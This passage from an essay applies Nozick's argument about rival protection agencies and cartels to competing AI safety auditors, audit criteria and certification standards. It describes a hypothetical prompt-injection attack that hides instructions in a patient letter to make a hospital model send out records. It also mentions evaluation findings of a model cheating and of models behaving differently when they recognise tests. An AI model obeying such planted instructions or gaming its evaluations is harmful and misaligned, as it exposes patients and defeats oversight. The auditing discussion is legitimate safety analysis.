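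Rothbard also points out that no known state grew out of voluntary subscriptions. Nozick described only a possible origin, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* restates the point as a challenge to the mechanism: if protection were close to a natural monopoly, there should be at least some historical examples of states that formed this way. Conquerors may have established states before protection agencies could develop into them, in which case the mechanism has not been tested historically.

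### Childs runs the process backwards

Childs's essay, which appeared in Spanish as *La mano invisible devuelve el golpe* (1998), compares Nozick's federation to agriculture. All the farmers in a country together have a monopoly on farm products, but only by definition. Childs accepts that an anarchist society would have a legal system, but he distinguishes a state legal system, which political decisions create and force on everyone, from a market legal system, which grows out of separate bargains. Two agencies might agree, for example, to draw an arbitrator's name from a hat or take turns choosing one.

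The comparison with farmers leaves out the fact that two protection agencies can't both carry out opposite verdicts on Ben. Childs is more convincing when he denies that protection is a single product. One company might patrol a neighbourhood, another might protect copyrights, and a third might insure people against crime without chasing criminals. The insurer never has to defeat another agency, so Nozick's reason for expecting one winner doesn't apply to it.

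Childs then starts from Nozick's minimal state and tries to get back to anarchy without violating anyone's rights:

1. A new agency copies the state's procedures and lets the state watch its trials. The state can't call these procedures riskier than its own, so it has no ground to ban them.
2. The new agency charges less, because the state has to pay for compensation and for watching its competitor.
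3. The state stops paying compensation, which only a moral duty made it pay. It is now an ultraminimal state again, and the people it used to subsidise sign up with the newcomer.
4. Other agencies enter and build good records. The state finds agreements with them cheaper than surveillance, and it ends up as one agency among many.

Nozick has to allow the new agency, since his dominant agency may punish only the use of unreliable, unfair or unknown procedures. He can dispute the effect of the lower price, because clients in his account want an agency that will prevail, and a discount doesn't make up for losing. Even with identical procedures, two agencies can reach different verdicts because they believe different witnesses. If the newcomer always gives way, its clients have second-best protection. If it and the state agree on a court, Nozick will again call them a federation. The discount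 might also be small, because compensation goes only to people the ban disadvantages, and nearly everyone else shares the cost.

Childs may still be right that a trusted newcomer could survive, especially if the state would rather accept its verdicts than fight over them. But his reversal would produce more new firms than new procedures. The new agency enters the market by copying the state's way of trying cases, and later entrants that wanted to avoid a ban would have reason to do the same.

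Childs also argues that the process Nozick describes does not work by an invisible hand, because an agency that bans its competitors' procedures does so deliberately. Nozick can reply that invisible-hand explanations often involve deliberate decisions. In Schelling's housing model, for example, households choose to move without intending to divide the city.

### Could arise or must arise

Sanders considers a case that Nozick left to his readers, in which each of three agencies beats one rival and loses to the other. He compares them to the boxers Muhammad Ali, George Foreman and Joe Frazier, and assumes that their clients are spread evenly over one area. He doubts that the agencies would end up with a common court. The first might make one deal with the second and a different deal with the third, and some pairs might make no deal at all. If such a mix of arrangements can last, Nozick has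 shown only that anarchy could lead to a single system.

Sanders doesn't consider this very damaging, because Nozick can justify the state by showing one way it could arise without violating anyone's rights. It is much more serious for a prediction about markets.

Sanders also argues that the dominant agency fails Nozick's first test for a state. It can't rightfully threaten to punish all unauthorised force, because it has no authority over quarrels between people who aren't its clients. The protection it owes as compensation goes only to people whose procedures it forbids, and only in their disputes with its clients. Nozick concedes much of this when he loosens his definition of a state. His best defence is that almost everybody would be a client, so few quarrels would fall outside the agency's authority.

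A commentary in Mises Wire uses that defence against Nozick, questioning why people would stop flocking to the winning agency while a substantial number are still outside it. Nozick needs some people to stay outside, because otherwise the agency has nobody to exclude or compensate, but he may not need many. He expects a few people with unusual motives to hold out, and the agency would owe compensation to even one person disadvantaged by its ban.

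Lind, in *The Failure of Nozick's Invisible-Hand Justification of the Political State*, objects to Nozick's view of human nature. In Nozick's account, people in the state of nature feud so much that they need agencies, yet the members of the dominant agency are decent enough to compensate people who can't make them pay. Lind argues that if people were that decent, they would have little need for agencies. Nozick can answer that decent people also feud, because they misjudge their own cases and often disagree about the facts. But people who overestimate the harm done to them will probably underestimate what they owe, so Lind's doubt about compensation remains. That doubt concerns Nozick's last step, after one agency has become dominant.

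### Why a network might become a cartel

These replies leave open how far agencies that arbitrate with one another would act together. The economist Tyler Cowen (1992), in *Law as a Public Good*, argued that they would cooperate well enough to collude. Caplan (1993), in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, disagreed but called the argument a major contribution, because earlier critics of anarchism had done very little to show why collusion would win out over competition.

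In a 1994 reply to the economist David Friedman, *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, Cowen calls protection a network industry. Shoppers don't mind if their supermarket is in a price war with its rivals, but clients do mind paying a protection agency whose decisions other agencies ignore. Agencies therefore need one another's cooperation before they can sell anything, and they need a way to deal with outlaws that reject arbitration, such as cutting off relations or using force.

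According to Cowen, agencies that formed a cartel could use the same penalties against a member that cuts prices or a newcomer that refuses to join. New entrants and cheating members usually break up cartels, but here neither could attract clients, because the rest of the network wouldn't deal with them. The network could then give each member an exclusive territory and start collecting taxes.

Friedman, who had defended private law in *The Machinery of Freedom*, answered Cowen in the same journal. By Cowen's account, Friedman (1994) argued that the network wouldn't have to punish outlaws, because they would have to settle their disputes by violence and would go out of business. He also expected a very large number of agencies, which would make collusion difficult, and he thought government officials were hungrier for power than businessmen. In his view, "restraints interior to the men with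 guns" are essentially what prevents a military coup, and a network's owners would have such restraints too.

Cowen replied that some outlaw agencies might be popular. An agency could promise never to hand over its guilty clients, and many people might pay for that. If it failed, it would be because other agencies had threatened it or cut it off. He also did not think that having many agencies would prevent collusion. The world has many police forces and local governments, and in his view they collude anyway. Much like Nozick, he counted the sources of final arbitration rather than the agencies. He also argued that if there were too many agencies to organise a cartel, there would be too many to organise the punishment of outlaws.

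This last argument works only if arbitration and a cartel need about the same amount of organisation. Caplan doubted that from the start, and argued in an unpublished comment, which Cowen describes, that agencies need only two-way agreements. These don't form a network and needn't lead to collusion.

Cowen and Sutter (1999) extended the argument beyond protection in *The Costs of Cooperation*. A group that provides a public good may need to impose sanctions on people who don't contribute, or to let a small minority collude at the expense of others. They wrote that the same conditions support business cartels and racial discrimination. They later called this the paradox of cooperation.

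In *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, Robin Hanson (2000) agreed with Friedman that outlaws would probably lose customers without much coordination against them, and with Caplan that network effects might be weak. But he shared Cowen's worry about collusion and proposed subjecting private law to antitrust rules. Those rules could restrain a cartel, though presumably someone with authority over the agencies would have to enforce them.

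### Agreements that enforce themselves

Caplan and Stringham (2003) argued in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* that Cowen had conflated two kinds of agreement. In a self-enforcing agreement, each member wants to comply as long as the others do, even if nobody can punish a breach. A price cartel is not self-enforcing, because each member gains by breaking the agreement.

Suppose two agencies, Able and Baker, have to choose a format for exchanging case records. They don't care which format they use as long as they both use the same one. The payoffs below are invented, and Able's are listed first.

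| | Baker uses format A | Baker uses format B |
|---|---|---|
| Able uses format A | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Able uses format B | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

If Baker uses format A, Able gets 5 by using it too and 0 by using the other. Once both have chosen the same format, neither wants to change alone, and neither has to threaten the other. The agreement gives them no power to use against anyone else.

Now suppose that the same two agencies agree to keep their prices high.

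| | Baker keeps its price high | Baker cuts its price |
|---|---|---|
| Able keeps its price high | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| Able cuts its price | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

If Baker keeps its price high, Able can raise its payoff from 8 to 10 by cutting its price. If Baker cuts, Able gets 4 by cutting too and only 2 by keeping its price high. Able gains 2 by cutting whatever Baker does, and the same is true for Baker. So both cut and get 4 each, although each would have got 8 if both had kept their prices high. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as in Nozick's table, but here the failure to cooperate is good for the customers.

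A cartel can keep both agencies' prices high if its members punish every price cut with a penalty of more than 2. If they notice only half of all price cuts, the penalty has to exceed 4 to have the same effect. The members also have to be willing to impose it, which may be expensive for them. Caplan and Stringham argue that agencies can solve the problem in the first table without being able to detect or punish price cuts.

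### Shutting out a newcomer

In *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, Cowen and Sutter (2005) accepted that a cartel takes more organisation than arbitration, but denied that arbitration is as simple as choosing a format or driving on the right-hand side of the road. When a client of Able accuses a client of Baker, each agency can challenge the other or back down. Each does best if it challenges and the other backs down, and worst if both challenge and a fight follows. If one agency is certain to challenge, the other does better to back down. Either agency's victory is therefore stable, but they disagree about which of them should win.

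An arbitrator can break the deadlock by telling one side to back down, ideally based on the evidence. But the agencies could still ignore the arbitrator and let the stronger one win every time, and an agency that kept backing down would lose its clients. To make arbitration work, the agencies have to decide who belongs to the network, who may judge, which rules apply and what happens to a member that defies a ruling. They also have to revise these decisions as agencies enter and arbitrators retire.

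Cowen and Sutter argue that by then the network can keep others out. Suppose a new agency, Young Guns, applies to join. The members vote against it and forbid one another to arbitrate with it. Young Guns must fight over every dispute or back down, and it will lose clients either way. The network might also offer Young Guns an arbitrator who favours the members as much as possible without making it worthwhile for Young Guns to fight.

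Able may be tempted to make a separate deal with Young Guns, since a fight would cost Able more than the case is worth. But the network can expel Able and stop hiring any arbitrator who works with outsiders, and such arbitration is easier to detect than a secret discount in a price cartel. Able may also lose clients to members that stand firm if it backs down, and the other members may help it if it fights. Unlike a cartel member, Able may therefore have nothing to gain from a separate deal.

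The threat of expulsion can also make members more alike. In one of Cowen and Sutter's examples, one agency lets its clients grow, buy and use drugs, and all the others prohibit this. If two-thirds of the members can expel an agency, they can make it choose between changing its law and becoming an outsider like Young Guns. Either way, the network would have one law on drugs, even though its members remained separate businesses.

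Cowen and Sutter don't think the network could fix prices immediately. Every member would be tempted to offer discounts, several might defect at once, and expelling them would hurt the network too. Cowen and Sutter think price competition might disappear later, if a core group began to tax people, but they admit this part is more speculative. They also take the existence of governments everywhere as evidence that groups can easily cooperate to coerce people. Rothbard would answer that those governments began with conquest, so their existence shows little about what arbitration leads to.

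### When cooperation hardens into exclusion

Merchant guilds are a better test. Cowen and Sutter describe how medieval merchants protected themselves by boycotting the cities of princes who seized their goods. As trade fell, each merchant who stayed became more valuable to the city, so the prince could credibly promise not to rob the few who kept trading. This gave merchants a reason to break the boycott, and guilds had to threaten them with expulsion. Guilds often then used this power to restrict entry.

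American colleges created the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) in the early 1900s to make college football less violent. They needed a body to write rules, identify colleges that broke them and arrange games. The association later barred colleges from giving athletes more than tuition, room and board, and in 1952 it approved measures to punish members that paid players. A rival association did not prevent these restrictions.

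Caplan and Stringham offer as a counterexample the Suffolk system, a club of American banks that the Suffolk Bank of Boston managed. Some members found Suffolk's rules too strict and its manner highhanded. Discontent led to a rival, the Bank of Mutual Redemption, and many of Suffolk's clients moved to it when it opened in 1858, although the market could supposedly support only one such clearinghouse. Banks could therefore leave a domineering network, even if they had to move together to another one.

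Expulsion is a serious threat only if members can't get what they need elsewhere. Suffolk's members could, once enough of them were ready to leave for the same rival. A college that left the NCAA by itself would presumably have lost many of the opponents it wanted to play. A group also needs a procedure for admitting and expelling members, which distinguishes an arbitration network from agencies that merely share a format. It must be able to detect when a member deals with an outsider, and each member must lose less by refusing the outsider than by being expelled. An arbitration network could meet all these conditions and still be unable to stop secret discounts. The market would then be closed to newcomers, but the agencies already inside would keep competing for one another's clients.

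## What happens when two AI auditors disagree

Protection agencies such as Ann's and Ben's may fight if they reach opposite verdicts. AI auditors can also disagree, but they don't send anyone to enforce their verdicts.

No published work seems to apply Nozick's argument to AI auditors, so the comparison below is original reasoning. The closest proposals are *Regulatory Markets* (2023) and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which private regulators compete to oversee companies. Both start with a government that authorises the regulators, so they don't show whether rivals would merge without a government.

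Suppose a developer sells hospitals a model that reads letters and updates patients' records. An attacker might hide instructions in a letter, telling the model to send the records to an outside address. The developer has added safeguards against this, and two auditors test them. Auditor P tries 2,000 known attacks. Six (0.3%) succeed, and P finds the safeguards adequate because its criteria allow a success rate of up to 1%. Auditor Q gives a few specialists three weeks to invent new attacks. They find one that works eight times out of ten, and Q finds the safeguards inadequate.

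P measured how well the safeguards resist known attacks, and Q measured whether a determined attacker can get past them, so their measurements don't contradict each other. The auditors disagree about what "adequate" means, which makes their dispute one about audit criteria. Ann's and Ben's agencies, by contrast, disagree about a fact, namely whether Ben robbed her.

### How honest auditors reach different findings

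Two auditors may both report on a model's "safety" but measure different aspects of it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 192 language models performed on eight safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Three factors explained most of the differences between the models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are and how they handle harm that depends on context.

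The same test can also give different results. OpenAI says performance depends partly on the harness, the setup around a model that affects how it uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. Results also depend on access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says outside evaluators often get limited model access, information and time. If Q could read the model's chain of thought and P couldn't, Q had a better chance of finding a weakness. Even one auditor can get several answers from one set of tests, as METR did when it counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in different ways.

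*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the developer provides. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the developer, but nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. The paper also says findings should expire when their assumptions no longer hold, because an update can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. If the developer changed the model between the two audits, P and Q tested different products.

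P and Q can settle some disagreements by rerunning a test. P can try Q's attack on the same version of the model with the same harness, whereas nobody can repeat the robbery to see whether Ben did it. If the attack works, P may change its mind without a fight or a judge. Rerunning the test won't help if P accepts that the attack works but still considers the safeguards good enough.

### Who has to choose between them

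The conflict between the two reports can remain unresolved for years. A hospital that wants to buy the model has to decide, but it doesn't have to accept either report in full. It might buy the model and not use it on letters from outside. Another hospital might trust P and use the model for everything. Neither hospital stops the other from following the auditor it prefers.

An insurer can account for the disagreement in its premium. Suppose it expects a leak of records to cost $10 million, and puts the yearly chance of a leak at 1% if P is right about the safeguards and 9% if Q is. Its expected loss is then $100,000 a year if P is right and $900,000 if Q is. An insurer that considers P and Q equally likely to be right can charge $500,000 a year plus its costs. A competitor that is 75% confident in P can charge $300,000 plus its costs and win the hospital's business, but it will lose an average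 of $600,000 a year if Q is right.

This gives insurers a reason to find out which auditor is better. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance on similar grounds, because insurers would stake their own capital on their risk assessments. Insurers would probably learn faster about leaks, which happen fairly often, than about catastrophes, which may happen once or never. They might also refuse to cover the model. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers already exclude AI-related harms.

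Suppose that an attacker steals a patient's records by Q's method, and the patient sues the developer. The developer offers P's report as evidence that it took reasonable care, a use of audits that Brundage and colleagues expect. The patient's lawyers offer Q's report. The court has to rule for one side, but it only has to decide whether this developer behaved reasonably, which may depend on when it received Q's report. If the developer had the report before the theft and did nothing, P's report probably won't help it much. Whichever way the court rules, P and Q can both audit the next model.

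The auditors' disagreement is closest to the situation Nozick described when a regulator can ban the model. The model can't be both legal and illegal for hospitals in the same country, just as Ben can't be both punished and left alone. If the regulator accepts audits from P and Q, it needs a rule for when they disagree. The rule could be that one favourable audit is enough, so P's verdict prevails, or that one unfavourable audit blocks the sale, so Q's does. The regulator could also examine the evidence and decide for itself. It has the final say under any of these rules, however many auditors there are.

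Nozick noted that people in a dispute can already go to a religious court, or to any other judge both sides accept, and he thought it would be easy to offer them many ready-made procedures. He supposed that they use the state's courts because only the state can enforce a judgment on someone who rejects it. P and Q resemble the private judges because their verdicts matter only if the developer accepts them, or if someone with power over the developer, or with money it wants, acts on them.

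### Who gave way in practice

Real disagreements between an auditor and a developer are easier to trace than those between two outside auditors, perhaps because developers often give auditors different jobs, as OpenAI did with its four embedded assessors. Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators usually work under confidential contracts and that developers sometimes don't name their evaluators.

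METR has disagreed with Anthropic's risk assessments at least four times. In October, METR (2025) agreed that Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage, but thought the model could be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. In March, METR (2026) questioned whether the alignment tests for Claude Opus 4.6 were sensitive enough, since a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

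In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

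Anthropic seems to have conceded some points about the reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) accounts for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to its report. METR still recommended that readers use the original review, so the criticism remained despite the developer's correction.

The dispute in November was partly about wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions fit 1.97 but give readers different impressions.

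Outsiders can't easily judge who was right. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

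On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. That brought Anthropic closer to METR's position, but the company didn't concede that the models it had in July had crossed a threshold, and METR could not have forced it to.

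Anthropic had more power over METR's reports than METR had over Anthropic's. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Nozick's dominant agency decides which procedures others may use on its clients, but in AI auditing the developer itself often decides what an auditor may see and publish.

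The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* provides wider evidence that auditors can't enforce their findings. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, they found no public response in which the company credited the finding and described a specific, proportionate fix. Companies may have fixed some problems quietly, so 86% probably overstates how often they did nothing. Policymakers took up 40 of a larger set of 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that developers fixed before release after the British and American government institutes discovered them, but those developers had chosen to cooperate.

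### Nozick's premises applied to auditors

Nozick's argument for a single dominant agency depends on several features of protection. The table applies them to P and Q.

| Premise about protection agencies | What happens with P and Q | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The service is worth less if a rival is stronger | Q's criticism weakens P's approval, but Q's agreement would strengthen it | Partly true |
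| The best rival services can't coexist | Both reports can stand, but a country can have only one ruling on whether the model is legal | False for auditors, true for a regulator's rulings |
| The client is the person protected | The developer is the client, and the audit mainly protects patients and hospitals | Mostly false |
| The agency can enforce its verdict | P and Q can only report, and may need the developer's consent to publish | False |
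| Clients leave an agency that serves them badly | The developer can leave, patients can't, and hospitals can only ignore the report | True, but with different effects |

The largest difference is who the client is. Ann buys protection for herself, so if her agency keeps losing, she suffers and has a reason to leave. The developer pays for the audit, or at least permits it, but the people the audit protects are mostly patients who have never heard of P or Q. If P misses an attack, they may lose their privacy, but they can't leave P because they never hired it. The developer can switch auditors, but it may prefer one that finds fewer problems.

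Still, a developer can gain some protection from an audit. Brundage and colleagues mention early warning of costly problems, evidence to use in court and the trust of hesitant customers. Only the early warning requires a good auditor, since the other benefits depend on whether courts and customers believe the auditor is good. If hospitals stopped trusting P, its approval would be worth much less to the developer, which might then hire Q. The threat of losing clients can therefore discipline auditors, but only if relying parties can tell good audits from bad ones.

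Rival auditors can also make each other's work more valuable. If Q's specialists had spent three weeks on the safeguards and failed to break them, P's favourable report would have become more convincing. Ann gets no such benefit when Ben hires a stronger agency. UK AISI argues that the science benefits when more parties attempt rigorous evaluations, because they approach the risks from different angles. Brundage and colleagues see a political advantage in private auditors, which keep power over AI oversight from concentrating in one institution.

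P also can't guarantee its clients that only procedures it considers appropriate will be used on them, a guarantee that helps Nozick's dominant agency stay dominant. Once the model is on sale, Q can run basic tests without asking P or the developer, as METR did with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. Deeper tests require access that only the developer can grant, so the developer can prevent both auditors from running them, but P can't stop Q from running either kind of test.

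In Nozick's argument, clients leave the weaker protection agency because it loses fights. AI auditors don't fight each other, so the argument gives little reason to expect a single audit firm. It gives more reason to expect a single gatekeeper in each territory, because when auditors disagree, someone may have to make one decision that applies to everyone there.

### Three ways the disagreement could end

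Nozick's three outcomes are still possible for P and Q, though different people would bring them about. In the first, one agency wins every battle and its rival's clients switch to it. For auditors, the equivalent of winning a battle might be a public failure that proves one of them right. If thieves use Q's attack against several hospitals, insurers may start to ask for Q's audits and ignore P's. But P can recover more easily than a beaten protection agency could, because it can match Q by adding the attack to its own tests.

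Relying parties might also settle on one auditor without any evidence that it is better. In Nozick's account of money, people in a barter economy accept goods that they expect others to accept, and each person who does so makes those goods easier to trade. A common currency can emerge this way without an agreement. Similarly, a hospital might ask for Q's report because its insurer recognises it, and the insurer might recognise it because most hospitals already have it. Money may be a better model for auditing than protection is, since it explains how people converge without violence. The same process could also lead relying parties to share P's criteria while they continue to hire different firms.

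In Nozick's second outcome, each agency prevails near its own centre of power. Similarly, Q might become the accepted authority on security and P on the accuracy of medical advice, or one country's regulator might follow P and another's Q. Nozick's clients have to move or switch agencies if they live near the rival's centre of power, but a developer can hire both auditors and sell in both countries. So even if each auditor prevails in its own area, it needn't be the only one working there.

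The third outcome is an agreed way to break ties. Nozick's agencies set up a court because fighting each other is expensive. P and Q have less reason to create one, since they lose little by disagreeing and may even gain publicity. The hospital, the insurer and the regulator are more likely to demand a tie-breaker, because they have to act without knowing which auditor is right. The insurer could pay a third auditor to repeat Q's attack, and choose a different one for the next dispute, much as Rothbard expected people to choose their arbitrators. A regulator would have more reason to use the same procedure every time, since a developer whose model it banned would ask why a competitor with similar audits could keep selling.

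## Network effects and fixed costs in AI auditing

People can settle on a common standard before any regulator chooses one, much as Nozick's barter traders settle on a currency. Nozick traced money to the difficulty of finding a trading partner, whereas Locke thought people must have agreed to invent it. A farmer who has wheat and wants shoes must find a shoemaker who wants wheat. The farmer can more easily trade the wheat for something more people want, perhaps salt, which the shoemaker will accept because others want it too.

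Middlemen speed up the move to one currency because they profit from helping others trade and often find it easiest to deal in whatever sells best. AI auditing already has middlemen. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026), the software company Fieldguide supports audits against the AI agent standard AIUC-1 and has had its own agents certified under it. Fieldguide presumably gains if more customers ask for AIUC-1.

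Nozick adds that a good must have some value of its own before anyone uses it as money. Similarly, an audit standard needs a few early users who find it useful while few others recognise it. The comparison is weaker on quality, because salt works as money once everyone accepts it, but an audit standard that everyone accepts may still miss an attack that steals a hospital's records.

### How one set of criteria can tip the market

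A network effect is a gain in a standard's value to each user as more others use it. Suppose six developers must each choose between two sets of audit criteria, A and B. B has better tests, and its advantage in quality is worth q to each developer. Each other user of a set adds b to its value. A developer then chooses A if

b × (other users of A − other users of B) > q

With b = 1 and q = 2, A needs a lead of more than two users. The table shows what the last of the six developers chooses, given the other five's choices.

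| The other five | A's lead | Choice if b = 1 | Choice if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 use A, 2 use B | 1 | B | B |
| 4 use A, 1 uses B | 3 | A | B |
| 5 use A | 5 | A | A |

If b = 1 and the others have split four to one in favor of A, the last developer chooses A even though it considers B better. This tips the market, because the one developer still using B now gains by joining the five that use A.

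All six developers would each gain 2 if they moved to B together. But a developer that moved alone would give up 5 and get only 2, so each stays. The arrangement is self-enforcing, like the shared record format of Able and Baker, so nobody has to punish developers that leave. The members of the Suffolk banking system escaped a network they disliked because many of them moved to the same rival.

The formula doesn't explain how A got its lead. If both sets had been available from the start and everyone had preferred B, the first developer would have chosen B and the rest would have followed. A 1989 model by the economist W. Brian Arthur helps explain this. In his model, some adopters prefer one technology and some the other, and they arrive in random order. If enough early adopters happen to prefer the same technology, its lead can grow so large that even people who prefer the other one choose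 it. Chance therefore helps decide the winner, which may be the worse technology.

Such an accident could happen in AI auditing this winter. The six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, so some may hire whichever auditor is available and accept its usual criteria. A few hurried choices could give one set of criteria a lead that has little to do with its quality.

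Network effects depend on buyers' expectations as well as the current number of users. The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed in 1985 that if buyers expect a product to have the largest network, they may choose it for that reason and so make the expectation come true. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) credits them with the point that network effects reinforce concentration, and applies it to the companies that supply AI models. Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to resist making their products compatible with others, while smaller firms tend to favour it. An auditor with the leading criteria might likewise be slow to support recognition agreements, since its lead matters less if relying parties also accept audits under a rival's criteria.

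So far each developer has had to pick one set, but a company can hold several certificates. Fieldguide has AIUC-1, a SOC 2 report and certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. In the four-to-one case, A alone is worth 4 to the last developer. If the benefits add up, both sets together are worth 7 (4 from A's users, 1 from B's and 2 from B's quality), so a second audit is worthwhile if it costs less than 3. Cheap second audits can therefore keep a minority standard in use. The Cloud Security Alliance has added AIUC-1 to its public registry of security assessments, and a manager at AIUC expects this to make assurance frameworks more consistent. If companies can reuse evidence for several certificates, they have less reason to settle on one.

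### What comparable results are worth

Nobody seems to have measured b for AI audits, but several groups want results they can compare. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, acknowledges that a lack of technical standards leads assessors to design their studies inconsistently, which makes their results hard to compare. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* also calls for standardised frameworks that people can compare across audits.

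A hospital choosing between two models learns little about which is safer if Auditor P has tested one against known attacks and Auditor Q has tested the other against new ones. Common criteria would help it compare them. They would help less if the hospital had already picked a model and only wanted to know whether it was safe enough, since it can judge that from one good report.

Insurers probably gain more. An insurer would like to know whether models that resist attacks in tests also leak fewer records in use. It can compare test scores with claims, but this is very hard if each model has taken a different test. With a common test, regulators would have to learn only one method and could more easily defend banning one model and allowing another.

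Developers feel these benefits only indirectly, through sales, premiums or easier approval. A developer that expects to score worst may even lose from comparable results (a negative b), because customers could see that it came last.

Network effects in AI auditing may depend more on how many parties rely on the audits, and how carefully they read them, than on the number of developers. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and a government or large insurer can read six long reports, even if each follows a different method. A bank that buys AI agents from two hundred suppliers can't read a long report on each one, so it may ask for a certificate it recognises. Network effects should therefore be stronger in audits of business agents than in audits of frontier models for catastrophic risks.

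The spread of AIUC-1 fits that expectation. KPMG, which holds the certificate for one of its own AI systems, lists Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other holders. It says the consortium that helps shape AIUC-1 includes more than 250 security leaders from Fortune 1000 companies. Schellman earlier reported more than 60 from the Fortune 500, a smaller pool, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Both firms also have an interest in the certificate's success, and security leaders who join the consortium may not yet require AIUC-1 from their suppliers.

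Demand for a familiar certificate may give companies no reason to be more open than it requires. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a company that sells AI chooses how open to inspection to be and how much effort to put into preventing harm. Customers buy only if its openness reaches a fixed minimum, which a certificate could set. The company chooses exactly that minimum, because more openness costs money and makes penalties more likely.

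How much effort a company puts into preventing harm depends on how easily its customers can change suppliers and whether outsiders can audit it. In a worked example with invented numbers, 0.60 units of effort would prevent all harm. If switching is hard and there are no independent audits, the company puts in only 0.23 units, and the chance of harm is 37%. Easier switching raises the effort to 0.33, and adding strong independent audit rights raises it to 0.60. By this account, a common certificate could become the dominant standard while companies do little more than they need to obtain it.

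### Candidates for common criteria

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, point out that one company's design can become a de facto standard simply because the market accepts it. Their example is CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its chips, which was once almost indispensable for training advanced AI. Even so, its position wasn't secure, because the Chinese company DeepSeek found a way around it for some functions. But most standards come from organisations in which many parties negotiate the text. AI auditing has candidates for both kinds of standard.

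Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. They recommend the first, which they consider the peak of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and propose the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The second level requires auditors to have more access to non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the company as a whole. Two auditors working at this level could still use different tests and set different thresholds for passing, as P and Q do. But a hospital that saw P's report marked level one and Q's marked level two would have a reason to give Q's more weight.

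AVERI, the nonprofit behind the proposal, is small. Brundage names six colleagues and describes it as a think tank that will run pilot audits but doesn't intend to become a large auditor. To have influence, it would have to get others to adopt its ideas, and it has already involved many of them. The levels appear in a paper with co-authors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, although the paper includes a disclaimer that authorship doesn't imply endorsement of every claim. AIUC also donates to AVERI, but no single donor provides most of AVERI's funding.

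AVERI staff also helped write AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the forum as a network of independent evaluation organisations. Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a "gold standard" with enough detail to act on. A gold standard might specify, for example, when a developer must discuss its training process with auditors and whether those talks should take place on the developer's premises.

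ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's system for managing AI, not the behaviour of its agents, as Zeltser explains in comparing it with AIUC-1. A developer could therefore document its risks well, assign them to the right managers, earn the certificate and still sell a model that is vulnerable to Q's attack. Accounting firms can enter this certification market, and O'Bannon (2026) reports in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* that one did so in July.

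Accountants also have the SOC 2 standard. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes a consultation that the accountants' institute opened in October on changes to the criteria. The consultation shows that a leading standard can change after it has won. In the earlier example, six developers were stuck with A's weaker tests. If A's owner improved those tests, none of the developers would have to move to B.

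The AIUC-1 standard comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the two organisations bill their joint offering as the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Schellman was the first firm AIUC accredited to audit against AIUC-1. Sensiba has provisional accreditation and will get full accreditation after an observed audit.

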